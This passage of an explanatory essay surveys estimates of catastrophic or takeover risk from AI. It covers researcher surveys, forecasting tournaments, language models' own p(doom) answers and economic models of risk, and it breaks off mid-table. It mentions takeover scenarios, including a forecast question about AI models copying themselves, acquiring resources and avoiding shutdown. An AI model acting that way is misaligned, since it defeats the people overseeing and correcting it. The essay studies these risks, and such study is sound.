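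## What surveys of researchers find

The claim that AI researchers see a 5% chance of doom usually comes from AI Impacts, a research group that has run four surveys of published AI researchers since 2016. The 5% is the median answer to a question it asked in October 2023. That question covers more than an AI takeover, and the answers ranged from 0% to 100%.

### The 2022 and 2023 surveys

In 2022, AI Impacts contacted a random half of the researchers who had published the year before at two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and received 738 responses (17%). In 2023, it tried to reach everyone who had published the year before in any of six leading venues, and offered each person $50. 2,778 people (15%) took part. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports both surveys.

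In the 2023 round, each respondent received one of three versions of a question on extinction, chosen at random. The general version asked for the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction" or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The loss-of-control version gave the cause as "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The third version kept the general wording but added a deadline of 100 years.

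Everyone also answered a question about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Assuming it would exist at some point, they divided 100% probability among five kinds of long-run effect on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

| Question (2023) | Respondents | Median | Gave at least 10% |
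| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| The same, through loss of control | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| The same as the general version, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |
| Long-run effect is extremely bad | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |

The mean answer to the general version was 16.2%, more than three times the median of 5%, because a minority gave very high probabilities. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, calculates that the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. Researchers therefore disagree about as widely as Carlsmith's reviewers did.

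### Why loss of control got a higher median

The median probability given for a catastrophe caused by loss of control was twice the median for a catastrophe caused by AI of any kind, even though the first is one kind of the second and so can't be more probable. The two groups' medians are inconsistent with each other, but no individual was inconsistent, because each person saw only one version of the question.

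Much of the gap arises because people tend to give round numbers. On the general version, 47% of people answered 10% or more and the median was 5%, so at most 3% can have chosen a number between 5% and 10%. On the loss-of-control version, 51% answered 10% or more, which was just enough to move the median to 10%. A difference of four percentage points in the share answering 10% or more therefore doubled the median. Two random groups of these sizes would differ by that much about one time in ten even if the wording had no effect.

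The difference between the two questions may not be due only to chance, since the one about loss of control also had a median of 10% in 2022, against 5% for the general one. A catastrophe may be easier to imagine when the question names a cause. Whatever the reason, the 5% and 10% figures describe nearly the same set of opinions.

The 100-year limit made little difference. Grey and Segerie give a mean of 14.4% with the limit and 16.2% without it. Taken at face value, these figures mean that respondents put nearly nine-tenths of the risk within the next century.

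Answers to the question about long-run effects averaged only 9%. They should be higher, if anything, since the question assumes that the technology exists and treats extinction as just one example of an extremely bad outcome. But respondents had to divide 100% among that outcome and four others, which probably made them think harder about the futures in which things go well. More people seem to give high answers when they are asked about a catastrophe on its own.

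### How close this comes to a probability of takeover

The loss-of-control version is the closest of the four to a question about AI takeover, but it excludes takeovers that people eventually reverse and doesn't distinguish control by one system from control by many. It also combines extinction and disempowerment in a single probability. AI Impacts acknowledges in its methods *FAQ* that nobody can tell how much of that probability belongs to extinction, and mentions some evidence that the share is low. Headlines about a "5% risk of extinction" therefore overstate what researchers said.

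Carlsmith's estimate combines several scenarios that Clarke, Carlier and Schuett tried to separate in a 2021 survey. They asked specialists in AI safety and governance how existential risk from AI divides among the scenarios, including one in which a single AI gains a decisive strategic advantage. The specialists disagreed considerably about which scenario was the most likely.

Other answers from the 2023 survey bear on individual steps. AI Impacts listed eleven traits and asked how likely it was that at least some state-of-the-art systems would have each of them in 2043. Taking actions to attain power was the only trait with a median answer below "even chance". On the speed of takeoff, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at all professions within two years of high-level machine intelligence, and a 60% chance within 30 years. Used as the chance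 of a fast takeoff, the 10% figure would be at the bottom of the range tried in the previous section.

These answers suggest that the typical researcher in 2023 was not picturing a sudden takeover by one machine. But researchers underestimated how quickly AI would improve. In aggregate, they expected AI to write a bestselling novel 20 years before it could produce publishable theorems or solve a long-standing problem in mathematics, so they expected the mathematics in the 2040s at the earliest. The hundreds of mathematical results that Christiano cited in November 2026 came much sooner. If researchers also overestimated the time left to solve alignment, their risk estimates were probably too low.

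### The 85% who didn't answer

A survey with a 15% response rate could mislead if worried researchers were more willing to take part. AI Impacts tried to prevent this by describing the topic in its invitations only as the future of AI progress. Of those who responded, 95% finished the survey. About 490 others opened it and answered nothing, but extinction didn't come up until the third page, so the subject probably put off few of them.

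Grace and colleagues also used public information to compare samples of respondents and non-respondents. The share of people working in industry was 61% as large among respondents as among non-respondents, but academics and industry researchers gave the same median estimate of 5%. People in Asia were somewhat less likely to respond than average, and those who had studied there gave a higher median of 10%. Correcting for the lower response rate in Asia would raise the overall figure slightly.

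The best evidence against a large bias is that the median was also 5% among respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. AI Impacts considers it highly implausible that concerned researchers produced the 5% by responding in greater numbers.

That is convincing as a reply to anyone who thinks the true median is close to zero, but a modest bias could still move it. On the question about long-run effects, 57.8% of respondents gave at least 5% to an extremely bad outcome. For the median of everyone invited to drop below 5%, the corresponding figure among non-respondents would have to be under about 48.6%:

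0.15 × 57.8% + 0.85 × 48.6% = 50%

This is a difference of nine percentage points, and differences that large exist within the survey. Among respondents with at least 20 years in their field, only 48% gave 5% or more. If non-respondents think like this group, the true median is a little below 5%. A 2019 survey of NeurIPS and ICML authors, which Grace and colleagues cite, found a median of 2% for an extremely bad outcome. A reasonable estimate of the median researcher's answer to that question is therefore anywhere from 2% to 5%.

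### What happens when the format changes

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) found a much larger effect in an experiment on college graduates from the general public, published in 2023. Some participants first saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then estimated the risk from AI as "1 in X". Their estimates were nearly six orders of magnitude lower than those of people who answered in the usual way. A full six orders of magnitude would turn 5% into 1 in 20 million.

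Both formats probably push people towards particular answers. A request for a percentage suggests whole numbers between 0 and 100, so someone who thinks an event is very unlikely may write 1%. An example with a 1 in 300,000 chance suggests that the right answer is a very small probability. The experiment changed the examples and the answer format together, so it doesn't show which mattered more. It also can't show which answers were better, but it suggests that many people have no stable number in mind before someone asks for one.

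AI Impacts doubts that its own respondents have the same problem. It argues that a researcher who believes the chance is one in a million would round it to 0% or 1% and would have no reason to write 5%. It accepts that many of the 0% and 1% answers might stand for tiny fractions of a percent, but replacing them with the true fractions would not change the median. Researchers who had thought a lot about the subject, and so had more opportunity to compare the risk with other unlikely events, gave a slightly higher median of 9%.

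The rounding argument is sound, but it assumes that people already have a belief to round. If the format helps create the belief, 5% could just be the number that comes to mind when someone means "unlikely, but worth worrying about". Nobody appears to have run the lightning experiment on AI researchers. The effect would probably be smaller for them, since they are more used to numbers than the general public. But even a reduction by a factor of ten thousand, instead of nearly a million, would bring 5% down to 0.0005%.

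Researchers' forecasts of when machines will match or outperform humans do depend on the wording of the question. In 2023 they gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every *task* by 2047, but a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every *occupation* only by 2116. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. On the question about tasks, the median wait was 17 years among people who gave the year in which they expected a 50% chance, and 34 years among people who gave probabilities for fixed years. The wording changed the expected wait by a factor of two to four, which is large for a forecast but tiny compared with the effect in the public experiment.

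Critics also object to asking about extinction at all. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticizes how the question was framed and reports the complaint that speculation about the future distracts from present harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy. AI Impacts replies that half of the respondents rated everyday dangers before the survey mentioned extinction. The spread of false information ranked highest among those dangers, with 86% calling it a substantial or extreme concern.

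University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers what worried them most about AI, without mentioning extinction, and let them answer in their own words (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026, *What are AI researchers worried about?*). Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* concludes from the replies that researchers mostly aren't concerned about that threat.

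The UCL replies are compatible with a median of 5%. A researcher who sees a 5% chance of catastrophe and a 95% chance of widespread misinformation could name misinformation as the bigger worry. People tend to answer an open question with what comes to mind first, so they might never mention an event that they would consider if asked for its probability. The replies are therefore good evidence that extinction isn't what most researchers think about day to day, but weak evidence about how likely they think it is.

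### Surveys since 2023

AI Impacts ran its survey again in 2024 but had not released the results by October 2025. The newer surveys used different questions and respondents, so none of them shows how much opinion has changed since 2023.

UCL surveyed researchers in the summer of 2024, before reasoning models appeared. According to Tech Brew (2025), 54% thought AI had more benefits than risks, 33% thought the two were about equal, and 9% saw more risks. AI Impacts, which runs a competing survey, points out that UCL's response rate was 4%. But even if every researcher shared AI Impacts' median, it would not be surprising if most expected more benefits than risks. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, and nearly half of that group still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome.

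The most useful recent figures come from a panel that the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) surveys regularly. Its experts include economists and technologists as well as computer scientists, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), so the figures don't reflect the views of AI researchers alone. In May and June 2026, FRI asked for the probability that AI directly causes a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the world's population dies within five years. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, also from FRI, gives the experts' median answers for two speeds of progress up to 2030.

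| Catastrophe by | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant in 2030. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical work. In the experts' estimates, as in most of the models in earlier sections, the risk depends heavily on how fast AI progresses. If the two scenarios were equally likely and nothing in between were possible, the experts' medians for 2100 would imply a 6% risk.

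This estimate also differs from a probability of takeover, because it includes deliberate misuse and excludes takeovers in which few people die. The same experts gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do at least $100 billion of damage by 2050. They most often expected the cause to be cyberattacks or errors in critical infrastructure, which suggests that much of the harm they fear from AI would not involve a system seeking power.

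*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 35% said that slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, while 39% chose faster progress. Opinion may well have shifted, but the two surveys differ too much to measure the shift. Researchers' support for slowing down also doesn't show how likely they think a takeover is, because someone might want to slow down over a 1% risk of extinction, or over unemployment.

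The choice of whom to ask can outweigh all these differences. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of the audience at an event at Harvard University, which adapted AI Impacts' general question. Before the event, the median answer was in the 40–60% range and the mean was 50.5%. Some of the gap from AI Impacts' 5% may come from the format, since the audience chose ranges instead of writing numbers, and from an added remark about AI development continuing "unimpeded". Two more years of AI progress may also have raised the answers. But most of the gap probably reflects who chose to attend, and a survey that people share because they are enthusiastic about the subject will have the same problem.

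### Asking the machines

Kauk put AI Impacts' general question, word for word, to 241 language models from 33 developers on 6 November 2026. He asked each model five times at every reasoning setting it offered. The median estimate was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of models gave between 3.5% and 15.8%. The models' answers varied a fifth as much as the researchers'.

The models also chose the most likely main cause from four options. Loss of control over AI received 88% of the answers, competition between developers received 10%, and organisational failures and malicious use received almost none. Multiplying 10% by 88% would not give the models' probability of takeover, because a model that gave loss of control 40% of the risk and each of the other causes 20% would still choose loss of control every time. The prompt may have encouraged this choice, because it described the option as the "inherent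 difficulty in controlling agents far more intelligent than humans", which makes the difficulty sound like an established fact.

The agreement among these 241 forecasters is weaker evidence than it would be if each had studied the question separately, because language models learn from much the same text. That text contains AI Impacts' question, its published results and years of articles about p(doom), and round numbers near 10% are common in it. Grey and Segerie's list of public estimates has 10% for Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, and 10–30% for Elon Musk. 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or similar authorities. Developers also train models to sound measured on contested subjects, which would discourage answers like 0% and 70%.

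A standard formula shows how little such agreement can be worth. If the errors of *n* forecasters have an average correlation of ρ, their mean is about as informative as that of this many independent forecasters:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

The 241 models provide as much information as two independent forecasters if the correlation between them is 0.5, and as much as 1.1 if it is 0.9. Nobody has measured the correlation for this question, since that would require knowing the right answer, but there is good reason to expect a high one because the models share training data. Adding the models' 10% to a pool of human estimates would therefore mostly count the human estimates twice.

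Two of Kauk's results are harder to explain as simple copying. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates, from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. Models that reasoned for longer gave roughly the same best guess but raised the top of their range. Perhaps more capable models assess AI's abilities more accurately. They may also just retain more of what worried people have written, or their developers may train them differently. Newer models did not give higher estimates than older ones, although AI became much more capable over the same period, which counts against the idea that the estimates track real capability.

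Kauk suggests testing whether models' answers change when developers leave published estimates out of the training data. If a model that had never seen a p(doom) estimate still gave 10%, that would be more interesting evidence than the answers of the 241 models that had probably seen one.

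## Forecasting tournaments and the forecasters' record

AI Impacts chose its respondents because they publish AI research, which doesn't guarantee that they forecast well. FRI has put similar questions to superforecasters, who have a good forecasting record. The superforecasters gave much lower probabilities of catastrophe than AI experts did, and months of argument barely changed either group's estimates. Both groups underestimated how fast AI would improve, and the superforecasters did so by more.

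### The 2022 tournament

FRI ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI and other global dangers. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants typically spent dozens of hours on it. They first forecast alone. Superforecasters and experts then discussed the questions in separate groups, and later stages brought them together.

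*Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* explains that FRI rewarded both accurate forecasts and written reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Teams competed for cash prizes. The organisers hoped the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill would lead to agreement, but Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* reports that this did not happen.

| Event caused by AI by 2100 | Median AI expert | Median superforecaster | Ratio |
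| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At least 10% of people die within five years | 12% | 2.13% | 5.6 |
| Human extinction | 3% | 0.38% | 7.9 |

Dividing the second row by the first suggests that experts thought about 25% of such catastrophes would end in extinction, and superforecasters about 18%. Dividing medians gives only a rough estimate, but the two figures are close enough to suggest that the groups disagreed mostly about whether AI would cause a catastrophe at all. According to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, the superforecasters considered nuclear weapons nearly twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100, and put the chance of extinction from AI by 2030 at one in a million.

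Readers of the results suggested several reasons why the gap persisted. Many participants were new to the arguments about AI, and AI was only one of several subjects. One participant noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, and another said that discussion declined over the months. The experts were also unusual in that 42% of them had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Worry about AI is common in that movement. About half of the experts dropped out before the end.

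### A second attempt

In April and May 2023, FRI tested some of these explanations with eleven sceptics and eleven people who were worried about AI (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, 2024). The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and had argued their case well. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject, many of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project.

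Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side. The two had to summarise each other's views and then look for questions whose answers might change their minds. The sceptics also read the main arguments for concern and questioned specialists from Google DeepMind and elsewhere. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

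The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The two groups' estimates never overlapped. At the end, the sceptics' highest estimate was 2% and the concerned group's lowest was 2.4%.

Even the fall from 25% to 20% had little to do with the sceptics' arguments. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because governments and the public had reacted to GPT-4, which OpenAI had just released. A fourth had moved some probability from existential catastrophe to AI takeover. FRI defined existential catastrophe as extinction or a collapse lasting a million years, which would not include a world in which AI systems rule over a few billion living people. The fourth participant's change would therefore leave an estimate of takeover the same or raise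 it.

The narrow definition doesn't explain the disagreement. When FRI asked for the probability that AI kills more than 60% of people within five years, the medians were 32% and 1%.

Misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the disagreement either. In a survey at the end, both sides listed mostly the same arguments for and against. But a reader of FRI's summary noticed that the sceptics, in describing their opponents' view, left out the concerned group's first argument, that survival requires many things to go right. Soares had made much the same argument to Carlsmith.

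### What would have changed their minds

The participants' best question, which would close the 5% of the gap mentioned earlier, asked whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down "in the wild". The calculation uses the estimates of two participants, given the pseudonyms Blake (a sceptic, at 0.2%) and Yael (a concerned participant, at 22.9%). If evaluators find these abilities, Yael's estimate rises to 30.5% and Blake's stays at about 0.2%, which widens the gap. If they don't, Yael's drops to 19.4%. Both thought the second outcome more likely, so the gap shrinks slightly on average, nearly all of it because concerned participants would lower their estimates if evaluators didn't find the abilities.

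Each group's most informative question was whether people who already shared its views would change their minds. For the sceptics, it was whether the median superforecaster in 2030 would put the risk of extinction from AI at 5% or more. For the concerned group, it was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers, including Christiano and Soares, would halve their estimates. Most sceptics said that the researchers halving their estimates wouldn't affect their own views at all.

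Someone who can't check a long technical argument may do best to watch whether people they trust come to accept it, even though this looks like tribalism. But two groups that do this and trust different people can go on disagreeing indefinitely.

The sceptics also started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the many large animals that died out after humans arrived. The sceptics gave little weight to theoretical arguments with many steps. In the discussion below FRI's summary, one reader thought this unfair to the concerned side, which has to argue in steps because it predicts a break with history. Another replied that a claim isn't any likelier because it is hard to argue for, and that long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong. The second reader is right on the first point. But "AI won't overpower us this century"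 is also a prediction about unprecedented machines, and the record of slow change is weaker evidence once AI itself is changing quickly.

### Agreement about the next thousand years

The groups gave much closer estimates when FRI asked about a longer period and a wider set of bad outcomes: extinction caused by AI, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in average life satisfaction to below 4 out of 10.

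| When AI causes one of these outcomes | Concerned | Sceptics |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100–2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200–3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time in the thousand years | 40% | 30% |

The columns don't add up exactly because these are medians. The sceptics' 7.6% for this century is about sixty times their 0.12% for existential catastrophe. The same eleven people could seem nearly certain that AI is safe or seriously worried about it, depending on which answer is reported.

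The last row shows some agreement between the two groups, but the median sceptic was still more hopeful about the whole period than at least three quarters of the concerned group. The groups also differed widely on when AI would displace humans as the main force that determines the future. The median answer was 2045 among concerned participants and 2450 among sceptics.

This 405-year difference is surprising, because both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. The sceptics expected a long delay after that because they thought some important tasks would still need people, robots would lag behind software, and society might choose not to use the most powerful systems. They gave the last possibility a 20% chance, while the other group gave it 4%.

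The sceptics' most vulnerable assumption seems to be that AI will take a long time to displace people. If a sceptic came to believe it would happen by 2045 and changed nothing else, much of the probability they put on later centuries would presumably shift to this century.

### How the forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Four of those 38 were about AI's results on tests. MATH consists of competition math problems, MMLU of exam questions in many subjects, and QuALITY of questions about long passages of text. The table, from FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual outcome.

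| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The superforecasters had expected the Olympiad result in 2035 and the experts in 2030. But both groups overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air, the superforecasters by a factor of about 30 and the experts by about 60, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general.

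Across all the scored questions, superforecasters and experts in their own fields were about equally accurate. Both groups did far better than educated members of the public, but individually they failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and another that extends the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, though even the medians didn't clearly beat the trend rule.

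The results of the four AI questions support the experts' view of AI progress, but how strongly depends on whether the questions count as four tests or one. If the outcomes were independent, the probability of all four would be about 0.2% by the experts' forecasts and 0.003% by the superforecasters', a ratio of 65 to 1. But the same improvement in language models lay behind all four, so a forecaster who got one wrong was likely to get the others wrong too. If the four are treated as one test, the average probabilities, 24.6% for the experts and 9.7% for the superforecasters, give a ratio of only 2.5 to 1.

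### Mathematics and time horizons since then

The underestimates continued. In August and September 2025, FRI asked its regular panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous mathematical problems that each carry a $1 million prize. FRI's *Wave 2* (2025) covers the answers of 277 experts. The median forecast was 20% by 2030, according to AIgazine's *LEAP Experts Forecast 18% of Work Hours AI-Assisted by 2030*, and 60% by 2040, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*.

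After fourteen months, on 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). The proof is written in a language that lets a computer check every step, and the community that maintains the language certified the proof the next day.

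An event with a 20% chance happens one time in five, so this result alone doesn't show that the panel was badly wrong, but it does fit the pattern of the Olympiad and the benchmarks. People who worry more about AI also don't always expect it to progress faster. In the 2023 collaboration, the concerned group gave a 10% chance that AI would solve novel mathematical problems by 2030, and the sceptics gave 20%.

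Neither group thought such a success would be strong evidence about the danger. The sceptics' median estimate of existential catastrophe was 0.12% if it happened and 0.10% if it didn't. The concerned group's estimate was slightly lower if it happened, at 20% instead of about 24%. By these estimates, the mathematical results of 2026 should hardly have changed either group's view of the risk. They may have judged this badly, since each forecaster spent at most ten minutes on the question and probably imagined a single impressive proof rather than hundreds in a month.

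An AI model nearly reached LEAP's year-end forecasts of time horizons before the survey had closed. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, experts and superforecasters predicted the length of the longest software task that any AI would complete with 80% success by the end of the year. Their medians were 3.4 and 3.5 hours, respectively. On 8 May, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

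The median expert in that survey expected AI to complete eight-hour tasks by 2030, and the median superforecaster expected this by 2028. If the 80% horizon has doubled every 3.6 months since May, as METR found for the 50% horizon, it passed eight hours around October 2026. This projection is rough because METR has changed its tasks in the meantime, but it would have to be far off for the 2030 forecast to be right.

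Superforecasters now expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) sooner than they did in 2022. That year, a group of them gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2048, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*. In the spring of 2026, LEAP's superforecasters gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree AGI existed before 2100 and, if that happens, a median date of 2047. That implies about a 40% chance (0.80 × 0.50) by 2047, though the comparison is loose because the definitions differ. The panel's experts gave the same 80% and a median of 2050, so the superforecasters no longer expect AGI later than the experts do. Both groups expect it decades later than the AI Futures Project does, and that project's forecasts have also proved too slow lately.

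### What a record on short questions is worth

One view is that the forecasters' record is the best evidence anyone has. People who weigh evidence well on questions that can be checked probably also weigh it better than others on questions that can't. A reader of FRI's summary argued that if an argument fails to move intelligent people who were selected for predicting well, that is a strong sign the argument isn't good enough. There is also some evidence of skill at long-range forecasting. Rosenberg and colleagues cite a study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock and others in which experts beat simple extrapolation on some types of question over 25 years, though their forecasts were much less accurate over that period than over two years.

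On this view, the recent misses should count too, as evidence against the superforecasters' low estimates. Someone who initially trusts the tournament's experts and superforecasters equally would average the experts' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38%, giving a 1.7% chance of extinction from AI by 2100. If the results on the four AI questions favour the experts by 2.5 to 1, the estimate rises to 2.3%, and at 65 to 1 it rises to 3.0%. The experts' better record can therefore at most nearly double this person's estimate. For someone who began with 90% trust in the superforecasters, the 65 to 1 ratio could raise the estimate from 0.6% to 2.7%.

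The other answer is that a record on short-term questions is almost no evidence of skill at forecasting a one-off event decades away. Most research on forecasting skill covers political questions that resolve within two years. In FRI's own data, accuracy on the 38 scored questions had practically no correlation with estimates of long-term risk. Good forecasters also disagree. In 2022, thirteen members of Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record, put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%, assuming no other catastrophe came first.

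Survival to 2100 wouldn't settle the argument either. The superforecasters gave a 99.62% chance that AI would not cause human extinction by then, and the experts gave 97%, so that outcome would favour the superforecasters by only 1.03 to 1. It would be weaker evidence than the result of the Olympiad question, which favoured the experts by 3.7 to 1.

The second answer is stronger overall, but it goes too far if it treats all parts of an estimate alike. The scored questions test beliefs about the speed of AI progress, which affect several factors in a takeover estimate, but not beliefs about whether AI systems will seek power or whether people could stop them. When Good Judgment's superforecasters reviewed Carlsmith's premises, their total was so low because they gave these later steps low probabilities, not because they doubted that capable AI would arrive. So the misses are a good reason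 to discard the superforecasters' dates, but a weaker reason to discard their optimism about control.

The LEAP experts' forecasts provide a way to estimate how much the dates matter. Their medians for a catastrophe by 2100, given in the previous section, were 2% with slow progress and 10% with rapid progress. Someone who gave rapid progress a 20% chance and slow progress an 80% chance would get an overall estimate of 3.6%. Raising the chance of rapid progress to 60% would increase the estimate to 6.8%. Here, too, a serious mistake about speed changes the estimated risk by a factor of about two.

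The panel's members disagreed, as Soares and Carlsmith did, about whether smaller disasters would prompt protective rules before a very large one occurred. The Forecasting Research Institute also found that both experts and superforecasters saw a 50% chance of the United States, Britain or the European Union restricting an AI model's initial release on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, days after the survey closed, the US government suspended all foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. This didn't count as restricting an initial release because the models were already out. The suspension is some evidence for the sceptics' view that governments will act, though keeping foreigners away from a model does little to stop the model from misbehaving.

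### Nobody collects on extinction

Prediction markets normally penalize bad forecasts, because anyone who sees that a price is wrong can make money by correcting it, but this doesn't work for extinction. The Manifold prices discussed earlier implied a 13% chance of extinction by 2100. On a market with real money, a "yes" share at that price would cost 13 cents and pay a dollar if everyone died. Someone who thought the true probability was 50% would still have no reason to buy one, because nobody would be alive to pay or collect the dollar.

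Someone who is sure that humanity will survive has little reason to trade either. A "no" share would cost 87 cents and pay a dollar in 2100, a return of about 0.2% a year, which is less than a savings account would pay. The price can therefore stay far too high or far too low for decades. A takeover that left people alive might cause the same problem if the AI systems in charge did not honour the bet.

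Sites that award points for accuracy, such as Metaculus, have a different fault. People will see the scores only if humanity survives, and in that case the best score goes to whoever put the chance of extinction at 0%. A forecaster who cared only about points would say 0% whatever they believed. Many people answer honestly anyway, but those who choose to answer aren't typical. 80,000 Hours notes that Metaculus' AI forecasts seem to come from people unusually interested in AI.

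A bet on extinction can avoid the payment problem if the sceptic pays first. For example, the sceptic could give the worried person $100 today, to be repaid with a larger sum in ten years if humanity still exists. At 5% interest, $100 would grow to $163 by then. A worried person who sees a 20% chance of extinction within the ten years should be willing to promise up to 163 / 0.80, or about $204. But a sceptic might demand the same $204 only because they fear the other person won't repay, so the terms of such a bet are an imperfect measure of probability.

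In the 2022 tournament, FRI scored participants on distant questions by how well they predicted one another's answers, which it could observe. This gives people a reason to think hard about a question that nobody will ever resolve. It also rewards them for guessing the conventional view, which is a serious drawback if that view is wrong.

Such questions are also easy to misread. When FRI launched LEAP in November 2025, it reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. The question had asked what percentage of the panel would choose "rapid" as the best description at the end of 2030. FRI corrected the wording after readers objected (discussion under Forecasting Research Institute, *Introducing LEAP*). An expert who was certain that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid" would have given the same answer as one who saw a 23% chance that the whole panel would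 choose it.

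## From probability to expected loss

A 1% chance that AI kills all 8.2 billion people alive amounts to 82 million expected deaths. Many people would consider that chance worse than the certain death of 82 million people, because after those deaths the survivors could rebuild. The expected number of deaths doesn't capture this difference. The economist Charles Jones acknowledges in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023) that his model treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the death of 10% of the population. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) gives an evolutionary reason for fearing extinction more, which is that when people die separately, others live on and have children.

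### The value of a statistical life

Economists convert risks of death into money to compare them with the cost of prevention. The value of a statistical life is the total a group of people would pay for small reductions in risk that together prevent one expected death. If each of 100,000 people would pay $100 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, the value is $10 million. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) reports that US government agencies use about that figure or more. At $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than the roughly $85,000 that the US economy produces per person in a year. That amount is plausible because it protects perhaps 40 years of remaining life.

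The figure is a price for small risks and doesn't make sense for large ones. At the same rate, avoiding a 50% risk would be worth $5 million, more than most people could raise. It's also an American price, too high to apply worldwide. Multiplying $100,000 by 8.2 billion people gives $820 trillion, several times what the world produces in a year. And the figure covers only the deaths of people alive now, so it leaves out the value of future generations.

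### Trading extinction risk for growth

In the first model in Jones's *The A.I. Dilemma*, AI raises consumption by 10% a year but brings a 1% chance of extinction for each year that people use it. Jones made up the 1% for illustration. He values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, or six times the average person's annual consumption. The expected loss from another year of AI is therefore 1% of six years' consumption, or 6% of one year's. This is less than the 10% gain, so people should keep using AI. As they get richer, a year of life becomes worth more relative to what they consume. They should stop when a year of life is worth ten times their annual consumption, because the expected loss then equals the gain.

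How soon they reach that point depends on risk aversion, γ, which here measures how fast extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. People should then use the AI for 40 years, which makes them 55 times as rich and carries a 33% total risk of extinction. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and wellbeing approaches a ceiling. People should then stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have run a 4% risk. If the annual risk is 2% instead of 1%, the expected loss is 12% from the start, and they shouldn't use the AI at all.

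Rich and poor people should also disagree about whether to accept the AI. If γ is 2, someone who consumes half the average values a year of life at 2.5 times their own consumption and would accept the AI even at a 2% annual risk. Someone who consumes twice the average values a year of life at 13 times their own consumption and would refuse the AI even at a 1% annual risk.

In Jones's second model, the extinction risk occurs only once, when people adopt the AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The table shows the highest risk worth accepting.

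| γ | AI brings 10% growth | AI brings infinite consumption at once | AI brings 10% growth and halves the death rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
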